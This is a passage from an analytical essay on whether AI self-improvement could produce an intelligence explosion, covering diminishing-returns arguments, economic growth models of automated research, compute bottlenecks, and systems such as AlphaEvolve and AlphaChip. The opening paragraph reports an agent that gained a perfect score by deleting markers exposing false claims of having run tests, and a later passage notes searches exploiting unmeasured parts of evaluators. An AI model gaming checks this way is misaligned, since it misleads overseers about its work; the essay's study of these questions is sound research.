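The system also had a problem like EURISKO's. When the researchers asked it to stop agents from falsely reporting that they had run tests, one agent got a perfect score by removing the markers that revealed the false reports. Scores can also mislead when no agent cheats. In a 2025 paper on the Huxley-Gödel Machine, Wenyi Wang, Schmidhuber and colleagues found that an agent's score on programming tests was a poor guide to how good its descendants would become. This is some of the little direct evidence about the proportionality thesis, and it suggests that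 a better programmer is not necessarily a better designer of programmers.

A machine that designs minds would therefore have as much trouble as people do recognising a better one. If it relies on a score, it may produce successors that score well without being better minds.

### One machine against a research community

Good's argument has a gap because he compares the machine with individual people, but AI development is the work of a whole community. A machine could surpass every individual and still be worse at designing AI models than this community.

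Chalmers's argument has the same gap. He calls the first AI+ "AI₁" and its creator "AI₀", and defines AI₁ as more intelligent than its creator. Any AI+ meets that definition if its creator is one person, but if the creator is a community of thousands, the AI+ might not be more capable than the community, and the series would not start. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) avoid the problem by defining an intelligence explosion as leading to systems that far surpass "biological humanity as a whole", but such a system is further away than one that surpasses each person.

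One way to close the gap is to copy the machine. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues in *Foom & Doom 1* that groups of people have built businesses and gone to the moon without help from any other intelligent beings, so groups of human-level machines could also carry out whole projects. This seems right if each machine can do everything a person can, including learning a specialism. But the copies would need different training or experience to work together as a laboratory, and compute to run their experiments.

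Even then, a group of machines equal to the existing research community would at first only double the number of researchers. That might speed up AI research a good deal, but an intelligence explosion would require the group to improve or grow faster than the problems became harder.

The engineer J. Storrs Hall doubted that a machine would try to do all this by itself. In a 2007 paper he reviewed half a century of failed attempts at self-improving programs, which had led critics to call the idea the "bootstrap fallacy". Hall took the idea more seriously than those critics. But in a later essay he argued that a capable machine would usually do better to specialise in what it did best and buy chips and software from others, just as a good chipmaker buys copper instead of mining it. If Hall is right, machines would improve at about the pace of the economy around them, although that pace might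 rise as machines did more of the work.

### Naam's calculation

The technologist and novelist Ramez Naam quantified diminishing returns in two guest posts for the novelist Charlie Stross's blog. Gwern's *Complexity no Bar to AI* quotes a passage in which Naam says that if designing a mind of intelligence N takes work proportional to N², an AI twice as intelligent as the entire team that built it could design a new AI only 70 per cent as intelligent as itself. With twice the team's ability, the AI can do twice the work, which is enough to reach an intelligence of √2, or about 1.41, and this is about 70 per cent of the AI's own intelligence of 2.

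This leaves out the work the team has already done. A team with intelligence 1 built a machine with intelligence 2, which by Naam's rule took 2² = 4 units of work. A designer with intelligence 1 can therefore do 4 units, and a designer with intelligence 2 can do 8. That is enough to build an AI with intelligence √8, or about 2.8, which is 141 per cent of its designer's. The next two reach 3.4 and 3.7, and the series rises towards 4. At 4, a designer can do 16 units of work, exactly enough to make another machine with intelligence 4.

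Naam's second post supports this reading. According to the caption to its graph, an entity with intelligence 1 can create one with intelligence 2, and Naam says that almost any non-linear difficulty makes the growth converge. His assumptions make growth level off, while the 70 per cent figure implies a decline. The table shows the results for three rules, assuming each generation has the same amount of time.

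| Generation | Work in proportion to N | To N² | To *e*^N |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original team | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| First machine | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Second | 4 | 2.8 | 2.7 |
| Third | 8 | 3.4 | 3.0 |
| Fourth | 16 | 3.7 | 3.1 |
| Limit | none | 4 | about 3.15 |

Gwern rejects the idea of decline for a simpler reason: an AI could copy itself, and so "design" a successor 100 per cent as intelligent with almost no effort. He also points out that intelligence levels off only if each step gets a fixed amount of computation. If a machine with intelligence 4 may work for four periods instead of one, it can do 64 units of work and reach 8. Going from 8 to 16 then takes eight periods. Each doubling takes twice as long as the one before, so intelligence doesn't explode but keeps growing without limit, by about one unit per period. More chips could make each doubling faster.

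Even with a ceiling, the result would still be important. A machine at Naam's limit would have four times the ability of the whole team that started the process. Gwern compares this with brains, where extra neurons also seem to bring diminishing returns. A person has about 113 times as many neurons as a cat and may not be 113 times as intelligent, but the difference in intelligence has changed the planet.

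Nobody has measured the exponent that determines which of these outcomes would occur. *The singularity is still closer than it appears* (Hertling, 2014), a reply to Naam, compares the question to estimating the number of alien civilisations, which means multiplying several poorly known probabilities. Economists have somewhat better data from research on chips and algorithms, which they use to estimate r, the returns to research effort.

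### Thorstad's objections to rapid growth

Thorstad argues that believers in an intelligence explosion assume growth so fast that they need very strong evidence for it. If intelligence doubled every two years, it would take about 20 years to grow a thousandfold. In a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence first doubles after 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months, and becomes infinite at 18 months. Such curves can fit past data well and still predict the future badly. A well-known model from 1960 predicted that the world's population would become infinite in 2026, but the population is a little over eight billion.

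Thorstad expects research to become harder for machines just as it has for people. American regulators approved more than 40 new drugs for every billion dollars of research in the 1950s, after adjusting for inflation, but fewer than one in the 2000s. He says the problems caused this decline rather than the researchers. He is probably right, but that doesn't settle how fast progress would be, since adding machine researchers might be much quicker than adding the human researchers who kept Moore's law going.

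His remaining reasons are that a single slow step can hold up the whole process, that energy and the size of atoms set limits, and that intelligence grows much more slowly than the hardware behind it. The last reason matters most for whether improving computers leads to better minds. The number of transistors on leading chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but hardly anyone would say computers became 33 million times as intelligent. In chess, Go, weather forecasting and the search for oil, exponential growth in compute has brought only linear gains.

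The examples from games are weaker than they look, because a different scale can turn slow growth into fast growth. Chess ratings use the Elo scale, on which a lead of 400 points means odds of about ten to one, so steady gains in rating are exponential gains in the odds of winning. Gwern calculates that a chess program rated 476 points above Magnus Carlsen's best would score 94 per cent against him. Hutter gives an extreme case, in which a chess program's intelligence, I, approaches 1, the value for perfect play. If one measures 1/(1 − I) instead, the same progress goes to infinity, though the program plays no differently. Chalmers accepts that his argument works only on some scales and wants one that matches people's intuitions. Weather forecasts avoid much of this ambiguity, because one can count how many days ahead they are useful, and by that measure they have improved slowly.

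In 2015, Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, discussed a different kind of limit, drawing on an argument by Matt Mahoney. A program that receives nothing from outside and makes no random choices can't acquire much knowledge by rewriting itself, because the original program and the number *n* completely specify its *n*th successor. Writing down *n* takes about log₂ *n* bits, so after a billion generations the successor contains only about 30 more bits of information than the original, plus a fixed amount.

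The argument is sound, but it rules out less than it seems to. AIXI has a very short definition, so a program doesn't need to contain much information to be highly intelligent. A successor might also calculate in a second what would have taken the original a century, even though neither has more information in this sense than the other. No AI laboratory isolates its programs from the outside world, and a machine that reads, runs experiments or talks to people constantly takes in new information, although some of it can arrive only as fast as the experiments run.

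### A few insights or many small pieces

Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated in 2008 whether one project could get far ahead of the rest of the world by improving its own AI. They later published their exchanges as a book, together with an in-person debate from 2011. They disagreed mainly about what a mind is made of.

Yudkowsky thought that general intelligence depends on a few deep insights. Human brains are about three or four times as large as chimpanzee brains and have much the same parts. They evolved within a few million years, yet only humans developed science. He concluded that a few design changes had made an enormous difference. A small group that found the right insights might build a machine that improved its own design and could leave everyone else behind within weeks or even hours. He explained EURISKO's failure by comparing self-improvement to the reaction in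 a nuclear reactor. If each improvement leads on average to 0.9 further improvements of the same size, one improvement produces only ten in total, including itself. If it leads to slightly more than one, the process keeps growing. In a later paper, Yudkowsky described the issue as one of "growth rates of cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much further ability a mind gains by using its present ability to improve itself.

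Hanson thought a mind consists mostly of many useful pieces, each contributing a little. He believed humans got ahead mainly because language and culture let them share what they learned, a process that took many people a long time. If so, AI would need huge amounts of knowledge and many methods, and a project that borrowed and traded them would beat one that worked alone. He admired Lenat's Cyc for this reason. He also pointed out that firms already use their own tools to make better tools, and none has taken over the economy by doing so.

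In a short comment on the book, Econlib agrees with Hanson that any superintelligence would arrive gradually, and adds that smarter creatures show no clear tendency to make themselves smarter. This is true of people but may be weak evidence about programs. A person can't make a thousand copies of her brain and test a change on each, but an AI system can already do something similar with the code around its model.

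Developments since 2008 partly support each side. A short training algorithm now produces models that can write, program and play unfamiliar games, and much of the measured progress in efficiency may come from very few inventions. That is closer to what Yudkowsky expected than to Cyc, a project in which people entered knowledge piece by piece. But this progress doesn't look like a small group getting far ahead by itself. The models learn from text that millions of people wrote, better data account for a large part of recent gains, and the leading companies need vast amounts of hardware and remain fairly close to each other.

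Whether skill at improving computers would carry over to designing minds also depends on which of them is right. If Hanson is right, a machine that keeps making existing programs a little better is already doing much of what designing a mind requires, though it will get there gradually. If Yudkowsky is right, such a machine might speed up the same programs indefinitely without finding the insight needed to design a mind, but a machine that did find it could improve very quickly.

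## Whether automated research would accelerate or run down

Suppose machines do all AI research. A discovery that halves the cost of running them lets a laboratory run twice as many, and the extra machines can look for more discoveries. But the remaining discoveries get harder to find. Progress accelerates if the number of machines grows fast enough to make up for this, and otherwise slows down. We can't tell from Good's argument which will happen, because it leaves out how much harder each improvement is than the last.

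### The growth equation

Economists compare the two effects with an equation that Charles Jones developed in 1995 for technology in general. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, apply it to AI in the form

d*A*/d*t* = *A*^(1 − *β*) × *E*^*λ*.

*A* is the quality of AI software, and d*A*/d*t* is how fast it rises. If *A* goes from 1 to 2, the same result takes half the compute. *E* is research effort, counted in researchers. The exponent *λ* measures how much extra researchers help. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress if *λ* = 1, but makes it only 1.4 times as fast if *λ* = 0.5, because they duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent *β* measures how quickly ideas get harder to find.

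Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate of *A*, *E*^*λ* ÷ *A*^*β*. If a laboratory's human staff is fixed and *β* = 1, the growth rate halves whenever *A* doubles, so each doubling takes twice as long as the last.

Automation changes this by making *E* depend on *A*. If software that is twice as good lets the laboratory run twice as many researchers on the same chips, then *E* = *kA*, where *k* is a constant. The growth rate becomes

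*k*^*λ* × *A*^(*λ* − *β*),

which rises with *A* only if *λ* is greater than *β*. Economists write this condition as r > 1, where r = *λ*/*β* is the returns to research effort, or how many times the output of a field doubles when its cumulative research effort doubles.

With r = 2, doubling all the research ever done makes *A* four times as large, so the laboratory can run four times as many researchers. The next doubling takes twice as much work as the last, but the larger group can do it in half the time. With r = 0.5, the laboratory can run only 1.4 times as many researchers, so the next doubling takes 1.4 times as long as the last.

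The step *E* = *kA* is exact if *A* measures how efficiently the machines run. If *A* measures how efficiently a laboratory can train them, better software produces more capable researchers rather than more researchers. Chan and colleagues then have to assume that the gain in ability has the same effect as a proportional increase in numbers, which they admit is questionable.

### Seventeen months or twelve years

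Chan and colleagues work through an example with *λ* = 1.40 and *β* = 1.01, so r is about 1.39 and the gap between the exponents is 0.39. Each doubling of *A* multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or 1.31, and so takes about 76 per cent as long as the one before. They assume the first takes 4.5 months, which is about the sixfold yearly gain that Ho, Denain and colleagues estimated. Progress is ten times as fast after about 8.5 doublings, and nine doublings take

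4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) ÷ (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months.

From then on, what now takes a year would take about five weeks. If the exponents are swapped (*λ* = 1.01 and *β* = 1.40), r falls to 0.72 and each doubling takes 1.31 times as long as the last. The table compares the two cases, with times in months.

| Doubling | Its length, r = 1.39 | Total so far | Its length, r = 0.72 | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
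| First | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Third | 2.6 | 10.6 | 7.7 | 18.1 |
| Sixth | 1.2 | 15.2 | 17.4 | 58.9 |
| Ninth | 0.5 | 17.3 | 39.1 | 150.7 |

If r is exactly 1, nine doublings would take 40.5 months. If r is below 1, the software would never stop improving, but the ninth doubling would take more than three years instead of about two weeks.

The 17-month figure depends not only on r but also on the current rate of efficiency growth and the gap between the two exponents. If efficiency now grows only threefold a year, the first doubling takes 7.6 months and all nine doublings take 29 months. At the original growth rate, halving both exponents leaves r unchanged but halves the gap, so reaching a tenfold pace takes about 17 doublings and 32 months.

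There is good reason to doubt the exponents. A *λ* of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, even though researchers would normally get in each other's way. The figures come from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025). Ho and Whitfill call exponents above 1 unrealistic, but hope that the data can still be used to estimate the ratio r reasonably well.

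### How to estimate r

If *A* has grown at a steady rate, *E*^*λ* must have grown as fast as *A*^*β*, so r equals the growth rate of *A* divided by that of *E*. For example, if efficiency doubles every 8 months and research effort every 12, r is 1.5.

Ho and Whitfill applied this reasoning to computer vision, reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) and language models. They took the growth of *A* from existing estimates of algorithmic progress and measured research effort by the number of papers published in each field. Their central estimates of r range from 1.2 to 1.9. The highest is for language models, with a 90 per cent interval from about 1.1 to 3.2. The intervals for the other two fields are 0.7 to 2.1 and 0.4 to 2.7, so r could easily be below 1 in either field.

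They also measured effort for language models differently, using OpenAI's staff and computing budget between 2022 and 2025. In natural logarithms, compute grew by about 1.3 a year, staff by 0.85 and efficiency by 1.1. Compute took about two thirds of the research money, so effort grew by 0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85, or about 1.15. Dividing 1.1 by 1.15 gives an r of about 0.96. This change moves the estimate for the same field from well above the threshold to just below it.

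The most important bias that Chan and colleagues describe comes from growth in compute. Some methods bring large gains only in large models, so part of the progress that these estimates attribute to research may come from buying more chips. Suppose *A* doubled ten times while research effort doubled seven times, which gives an r of 1.43. If four of those doublings appeared only because the models had grown, r at a fixed scale would be 6 ÷ 7, or 0.86. This lower figure would apply to laboratories that improved their software without adding chips.

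Other errors may make the estimates too low. Most estimates leave out improvements made after pretraining. They also leave out some of the effort that contributes to progress, since language-model researchers borrowed ideas from computer vision and companies borrow from universities. Ho and Whitfill think academic research probably grew more slowly than company research, so including it would reduce the growth of *E* and raise r.

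Another problem is that the estimates use the cost of training, while the number of automated researchers a laboratory can run depends on the cost of running them. Nobody knows whether the returns to research are similar for both. An r above 1 is plausible, but I would not rely much on the central figures, and the correction for compute could be large enough to bring r below 1.

Even if r is above 1 now, it can't stay there, because no algorithm can keep getting more efficient forever. Progress could still accelerate a lot before r falls. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) gives a probability of about 60 per cent that such an explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one.

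### Researchers who have to wait for chips

The equation includes the number of researchers but not the compute they need for experiments. Suppose a laboratory has enough chips for 1,000 experiments a week. If every idea needs its own experiment and nobody can tell in advance which ideas are good, a million researchers will get no more results than a thousand. They will get more if they can use the extra thought to choose better experiments or to learn the same thing from smaller ones.

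Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, *σ*. When *σ* is above 1, thought can replace experiments fairly easily. When it is below 1, a shortage of either holds back the whole laboratory. If compute and researchers start out equally important, research output is

(½*K*^*ρ* + ½*L*^*ρ*)^(1/*ρ*), with *ρ* = (*σ* − 1)/*σ*,

where *K* is compute and *L* is the number of researchers, both set to 1 at the start. For *σ* = 1 the formula becomes the square root of *K* × *L*. The table gives the speed-up when only the number of researchers grows.

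| *σ* | 10 times the researchers | 1,000 times | A million times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 330 | 320,000 | no limit |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | no limit |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

*Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* gives an example with a *ρ* of −0.2 (a *σ* of 0.83), in which an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up progress only about 30 times. Because of this ceiling, feedback through software alone would have to run down eventually. But research at even ten times today's speed would count as an explosion for most purposes.

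Fixed compute also reduces r when *σ* is 1, even though there is no ceiling. Ho and Whitfill calculate that if compute accounts for two thirds of research, extra researchers affect only the other third, so r is only a third as large. All their estimates of r then fall below 1. The same correction lowers *λ* in Chan's example from 1.40 to 0.47, so nine doublings take more than 23 years instead of 17 months.

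Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate which row of such a table is closest to the truth. They collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. For each observation, they estimated the number of employees, average wages, research compute and the price of renting chips. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over this period. *σ* is greater than 1 if companies respond to a 1 per cent fall in the relative price of compute by increasing compute per employee by more than 1 per cent.

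Their first model does this calculation directly and gives a *σ* of 2.58, which means compute and researchers can easily replace each other. Their second model counts experiments close in size to the company's largest training run, because small experiments may not show what works in a large model, and gives a *σ* of −0.10. In economic theory *σ* can't be negative, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A *σ* of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

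The answers differ because one model uses the price of a unit of compute and the other uses the price of a near-frontier experiment. If compute falls to a tenth of its former price while the largest training run grows a hundredfold, a near-frontier experiment costs ten times as much as before. The companies also spent a growing share of their money on compute. This suggests that compute is replacing labour if the relevant price has fallen, but that labour cannot replace compute if the price has risen.

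Neither estimate is strong. Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company's research compute was always one third of its training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This implies that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, which seriously weakens the second model. Some wages came from job advertisements, and the staff figures include people who don't do research. But the disagreement is important because if *σ* is below 1, an explosion through software alone requires ideas to get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu consider that fairly implausible.

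Better algorithms reduce the compute that experiments need if the company's aim is to train today's models more efficiently, because a smaller training run needs smaller experiments. If the company instead uses the saved compute to train a more capable model, its largest run uses as much compute as before, and so do experiments of nearly that size. A shortage of chips may therefore hinder the design of more capable models more than the optimisation of existing ones.

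### Better chips as well as better software

Automated researchers could also improve the chips they run on. The usual evidence that chips are getting harder to improve also suggests high returns to research. Between 1971 and 2014, transistor density doubled about every two years, or roughly 21 times, while research effort grew 18-fold, or about four doublings. Dividing the first number of doublings by the second, as Ho and Whitfill did, gives an r of about 5. This figure is rough because density is not the same as calculation per dollar, and the industry was also building increasingly expensive factories. Still, extra effort seems to have produced much higher returns in chip research than in research on AI software.

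The chip loop is slow for other reasons. A laboratory can copy a better program to all its machines the day it is ready, but a better chip must be designed, manufactured and installed in a data centre before it can run any automated researchers. New chips also add only a little to the existing stock. If chips that are twice as fast replace a tenth of the old ones, total compute rises by 10 per cent, whereas a program that is twice as efficient immediately doubles the number of researchers. New designs for existing factories would arrive sooner than new manufacturing processes, but both take far longer than a software update. Chan and colleagues therefore expect the software loop to matter more in the near term.

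However, new chips also supply compute for experiments, so the two loops can reinforce each other. The number of automated researchers depends on software efficiency multiplied by chip performance, so in the simplest model the returns add. If r is 0.7 for software and 0.5 for chips, neither loop could sustain an acceleration alone, but together they could, with a combined r of 1.2.

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, derive a general condition for explosive growth when many kinds of research improve each other. They also include an economic loop, in which higher output funds more research. Growth becomes explosive if these loops together outweigh diminishing returns. In their simulation, automating all software research and 5 per cent of the work in other sectors makes output infinite within six years. Davidson and colleagues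 call the simulation simple, and it relies on recent trends in AI progress, which are among the least certain numbers in this subject. Under the general condition, growth could still become explosive if r for software were below 1, but it would also depend on factories and investment and would probably take years.

### The time between rounds

In Chan's example, the ninth doubling takes about half a month, although training a leading model can take three months or more. The equation allows this because it treats progress as continuous, as if each discovery immediately made every researcher better.

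In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) replaces this continuous process with separate rounds. He calls the time from one improved system to the next the generation time. Suppose a system's ability starts at 2, the generation time is one year, and each round adds the square of the system's current ability. Its ability rises to 6, then 42, then 1,806, and is above three million after four years. The corresponding continuous equation, starting from the same place, reaches infinity after six months.

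Ord proves that ability can become infinite in a finite time only if infinitely many rounds fit into that time. The rounds must therefore shrink towards zero fast enough for their total length to be finite. Rounds that halve in length each time meet this condition, as in Solomonoff's speed explosion, but rounds of 1, ½, ⅓ and ¼ of a year and so on do not, because their sum grows without limit. If every round takes at least a week, or even a second, ability cannot become infinite in a finite time, however much each round achieves.

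Nobody expects a real machine to reach infinity, so the practical effect is on timing. If the researchers in Chan's example improve only at the end of each three-month round, *A* reaches 512 times its starting value (nine doublings) during the tenth round, between 27 and 30 months after the start instead of 17. The acceleration comes later but is still very steep, with *A* growing about fivefold in that round alone.

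Laboratories might shorten the rounds by training more efficiently, or improve an existing model after its first training instead of waiting for a new one. But as Ord points out, each round probably has some minimum length.

### Work that more researchers cannot speed up

The size of the starting workforce is also hard to estimate. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips can generate about 10¹³ tokens a day. In one set of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens on work lasting up to eight hours. Dividing the daily total by that number gives the equivalent of about 20 million researchers, or between 2 million and 200 million after allowing for error. This assumes that machines as good as expert researchers would need no more computing power than current ones.

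Suppose they replaced a human staff of 2,000. Research effort would immediately grow 10,000-fold, and with *λ* = 1.40 progress would become about 400,000 times as fast. Efficiency would then double in about half a minute, which is absurd. Even with *λ* = 0.5, the first doubling would take less than a day and a half. Chan's estimate of 17 months leaves out this initial jump because it starts from today's pace. The equation came from economies whose inputs grow by a few per cent a year, and it sets no limit on how many people can usefully work at once.

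*Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) proposes adding such a limit. It gives the example of engineers trying to make a factory's robots more productive. No number of engineers could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they need several rounds of finding, making and testing changes. An accurate simulator of the production line would let them test many changes at once, so the limit can rise as tools improve.

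AI research has the same problem, since many steps in a training run must wait for earlier ones to finish. A laboratory can't avoid this by trying every possible model at once, because there are far too many. Researchers also have to share results and avoid repeating each other's work. This should be easier for machines than for people, because a new copy can start with everything earlier copies wrote down. But identical copies tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

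The outcome in Trammell's model depends on how fast the ability to divide up research improves. If it keeps pace with the number of researchers, the standard equation still holds. If it grows more slowly than the number of researchers but faster than technology itself, progress still explodes, but more slowly. If it only keeps up with ordinary growth, automation might raise the rate of progress once without making it accelerate further. Historical estimates of r can't distinguish these cases, because the supply of researchers never grew fast enough to test the limit. Trammell proposes giving ever larger groups of AI agents the same research problem and recording when extra agents stop helping. Nobody has yet published such a measurement at the scale that matters.

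### Whether the feedback sustains itself yet

Machines don't yet do all AI research, but their help might already be enough to keep progress accelerating. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Tom Cunningham and colleagues, defines a self-sustaining acceleration as one in which AI speeds up its own progress without any growth in human labour, training compute or other outside inputs.

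In the basic model, better algorithms affect the search for further algorithms in two ways. They change how hard the next ones are to find, and they make AI a more capable research assistant. The strength of the second effect is the product of its two steps. If 1 per cent better algorithms make AI 0.5 per cent more capable, and each 1 per cent gain in capability raises research output by 1.2 per cent, the strength is 0.5 × 1.2, or 0.6. If the first effect has a strength of 0.2, the total is 0.8. The acceleration would sustain itself only if the total exceeded 1.

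Cunningham and colleagues then use a scale from Epoch AI that combines models' scores on many tests. They calculate that each extra point would have to make AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. From reports of how much AI speeds up engineers, they estimate that each point gained since the launch of coding agents has raised productivity by about 9 per cent. Over ten points, that multiplies productivity by 2.4, short of the factor of 4 implied by the 15 per cent threshold.

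They conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough but seems to be getting stronger. Both figures are rough. Companies' reports of faster engineering may overstate the gain in research, since an engineer who writes code twice as fast still has to wait for chips. Progress can still speed up below the threshold, but only while companies keep adding compute or people.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, by Karthik Tadepalli, is a little more favourable to an explosion. It estimates the returns for efficiency at 1.07, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.45 to 2.52. In simulations that vary all the uncertain inputs, an explosion occurs 49 per cent of the time. It never occurs in the fifth of simulations where efficiency grows slowest, but occurs in 85 per cent of those in the fifth where it grows fastest. Existing estimates of that growth differ by a factor of ten,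 so the 49 per cent mostly reflects uncertainty about it. The model also leaves out the compute needed for experiments, and including it could make an explosion less likely.

### More researchers or better ones

In most of these models, machines become cheaper and more numerous but not necessarily more intelligent, so Ord calls the result an efficiency explosion or a labour explosion. Cunningham and colleagues say that the compute needed to match the text prediction of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. A laboratory can now train 700 such models with the compute that one required in 2019, but each is still no better than GPT-2. Ho and Whitfill suspect that even infinitely many copies of GPT-2 would have little effect on the world.

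The growth equation leaves out this difference. It counts researchers as if they were interchangeable, which, Tadepalli points out, implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better research than the person who led the development of the first GPT models. Ord regards growth models like this one as a lower bound, because machines could also work on becoming more intelligent and would presumably do so when that was more effective. That is reasonable if the machines know how to become more intelligent. If a higher level of ability depends on a discovery that none of them can make, adding copies may not help.

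Tadepalli's own model includes capability, defined as the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. The tasks that only people can do then limit how much AI can speed up research. With his figures for how poorly one task substitutes for another, unlimited compute could speed it up at most about 6 times if machines did half the tasks, and about 370 times if they did 90 per cent. He estimates the returns for capability at 3.45, with an interval from 0.60 to 8.22. He bases this estimate on the growing length of the software and research tasks that models can complete, so it measures how quickly machines take over work that people already do, not whether they would discover a kind of thinking that neither people nor machines have yet.

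A self-sustaining acceleration might also be narrow. Cunningham and colleagues consider the possibility that AI keeps getting better at the tasks involved in improving AI without improving much at anything else. This could happen because machines can check the results of many of these tasks quickly. An automated researcher can change a training program, run it and see whether the error falls, whereas a biologist may have to wait months for results from cells or patients. The loop could then have an r well above 1 and still produce mainly faster and cheaper versions of the same abilities.

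## What AI systems achieve at each task

AI systems already work on both tasks. They speed up programs and lay out chips, and they also train other AI models and write research papers. They have done best where a person has fixed the goal and a computer can score each attempt quickly. Most optimisation and some AI research meet both conditions.

### How AlphaEvolve improves programs

In 2025 Alexander Novikov and colleagues at Google DeepMind described AlphaEvolve, a system that improves programs by repeatedly varying them and keeping the better versions. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), the user describes the problem in ordinary language and provides a first program, typically a naive solution. The user must also provide an evaluator, a program that scores every candidate.

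AlphaEvolve then works in rounds. It picks some of the better programs found so far and has a language model change them. It compiles and runs the new versions, and the evaluator scores them. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) explains that only correct programs with high scores join the collection that later rounds draw on. The system also preserves variety, because a collection of only the highest scorers would soon consist of near-copies. For instance, it may keep the best short program alongside a long one that scores higher, because a later change might improve the short one more.

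*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) compares this to natural selection, with the language model generating mutations and the evaluator selecting which survive. These mutations are much better than random ones because the model was trained on a lot of existing code. Lenat found with EURISKO that small changes to a rule of thumb seldom produced anything meaningful, and using a language model avoids much of that problem.

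Google used AlphaEvolve on its own data centres, where software decides which machine runs each job. A job that takes nearly all of a machine's processors but little of its memory leaves memory that no other job can use. AlphaEvolve found a short formula for choosing machines that wastes less capacity this way. Google tested the formula in a simulator and then deployed it. Novikov and colleagues report that it recovers an average of 0.7 per cent of the company's computing resources worldwide.

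AlphaEvolve also improved kernels, the short programs that do the heaviest calculations on a chip. For the matrix multiplications used in training Gemini, Google's language model, it found better rules for dividing the matrices into blocks. The kernels ran 23 per cent faster on average, which shortened Gemini's training by 1 per cent. A 23 per cent speed-up cuts running time by about 19 per cent, so these kernels must have taken up only about a twentieth of the training time. *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025), a survey of AI systems for science, also lists improvements to compiler-generated code, including one that made a kernel for the transformer's main calculation 32 per cent faster.

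The result for chip circuits was smaller. AlphaEvolve removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit in a TPU, and Google's engineers confirmed that the circuit still gave the right answers. But the standard design software used later in the process independently found the same saving, so AlphaEvolve just found it earlier.

AlphaEvolve also found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Strassen's method needs when applied twice. Used at every level of recursion on matrices with 4,096 rows, the new algorithm would need about 12 per cent fewer multiplications than Strassen's. As with Strassen's method, the saving in running time could be much smaller.

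These are Google's own figures. The percentages are far smaller than the 50,000-fold speed-up of the matrix program, but that program started out badly written, while experts had already tuned most of what AlphaEvolve worked on. A 0.7 per cent saving is also valuable across all of Google's machines. Gemini models supply AlphaEvolve's mutations, so the system slightly sped up the training of its successor.

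People still had to decide what to score. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* describes experts who used AlphaEvolve for mathematics and spent many months finding the constraints and scoring rules that led it to valid solutions. A search for high scores will exploit anything the evaluator doesn't measure. If a scheduler's evaluator counted only how full the machines were, the search might produce a scheduler that left urgent jobs waiting. The experts' constraints and scoring rules amount to a specification, which is very hard to write for general problem-solving.

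### The dispute over AlphaChip

AlphaChip, another Google system, arranges the large blocks of a chip, such as its memories. It places one block at a time, and the finished layout is scored on how long and how crowded the wires are. Over many layouts it learns which placements lead to good scores, and it can apply what it has learned to a new chip. Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2021 that it produced layouts at least as good as those of human experts in under six hours. Google says it has used the system for several generations of TPUs.

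In 2023 Andrew Kahng's group at the University of California, San Diego, tried to reproduce the method and compared it with older ones, including simulated annealing, a search that makes random changes and accepts some bad ones early on to avoid getting stuck. The older methods and a commercial design program mostly did better. Goldie, Mirhoseini and Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, replied in 2024 that the group had not trained the system on other chips first, had given it far less computing power than in the original paper, and had stopped training too soon. Critics answered that Google had tested its system on private chip designs, so nobody outside the company could repeat the original comparison. *Nature* attached a warning to the paper in 2023, removed it a year later and published an addendum.

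Google's continued use of AlphaChip is good evidence that its layouts are worth manufacturing. Critics dispute whether the system beats the best conventional software given the same computing time, and continued use isn't evidence that it does. The dispute has lasted for years, even though layouts can be scored numerically, because wire length only approximates the speed, power use and cost of the finished chip, and because both sides can reasonably disagree about how much computing each method should get.

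### Faster training code

Anthropic gives each new Claude model the same test, which is to make code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average. By April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview had made it about 52 times faster, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

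Anthropic warns in a footnote that the size of the speed-up depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and cautions against reading it as a gain in real training. The comparison between models is more useful because they all started with the same code. The comparison with a person is weaker because the human figure covers only one working day, and a researcher given a month might find many of the same improvements. Still, a day is a realistic amount of time to spend on such a task, and within that time the model did far better.

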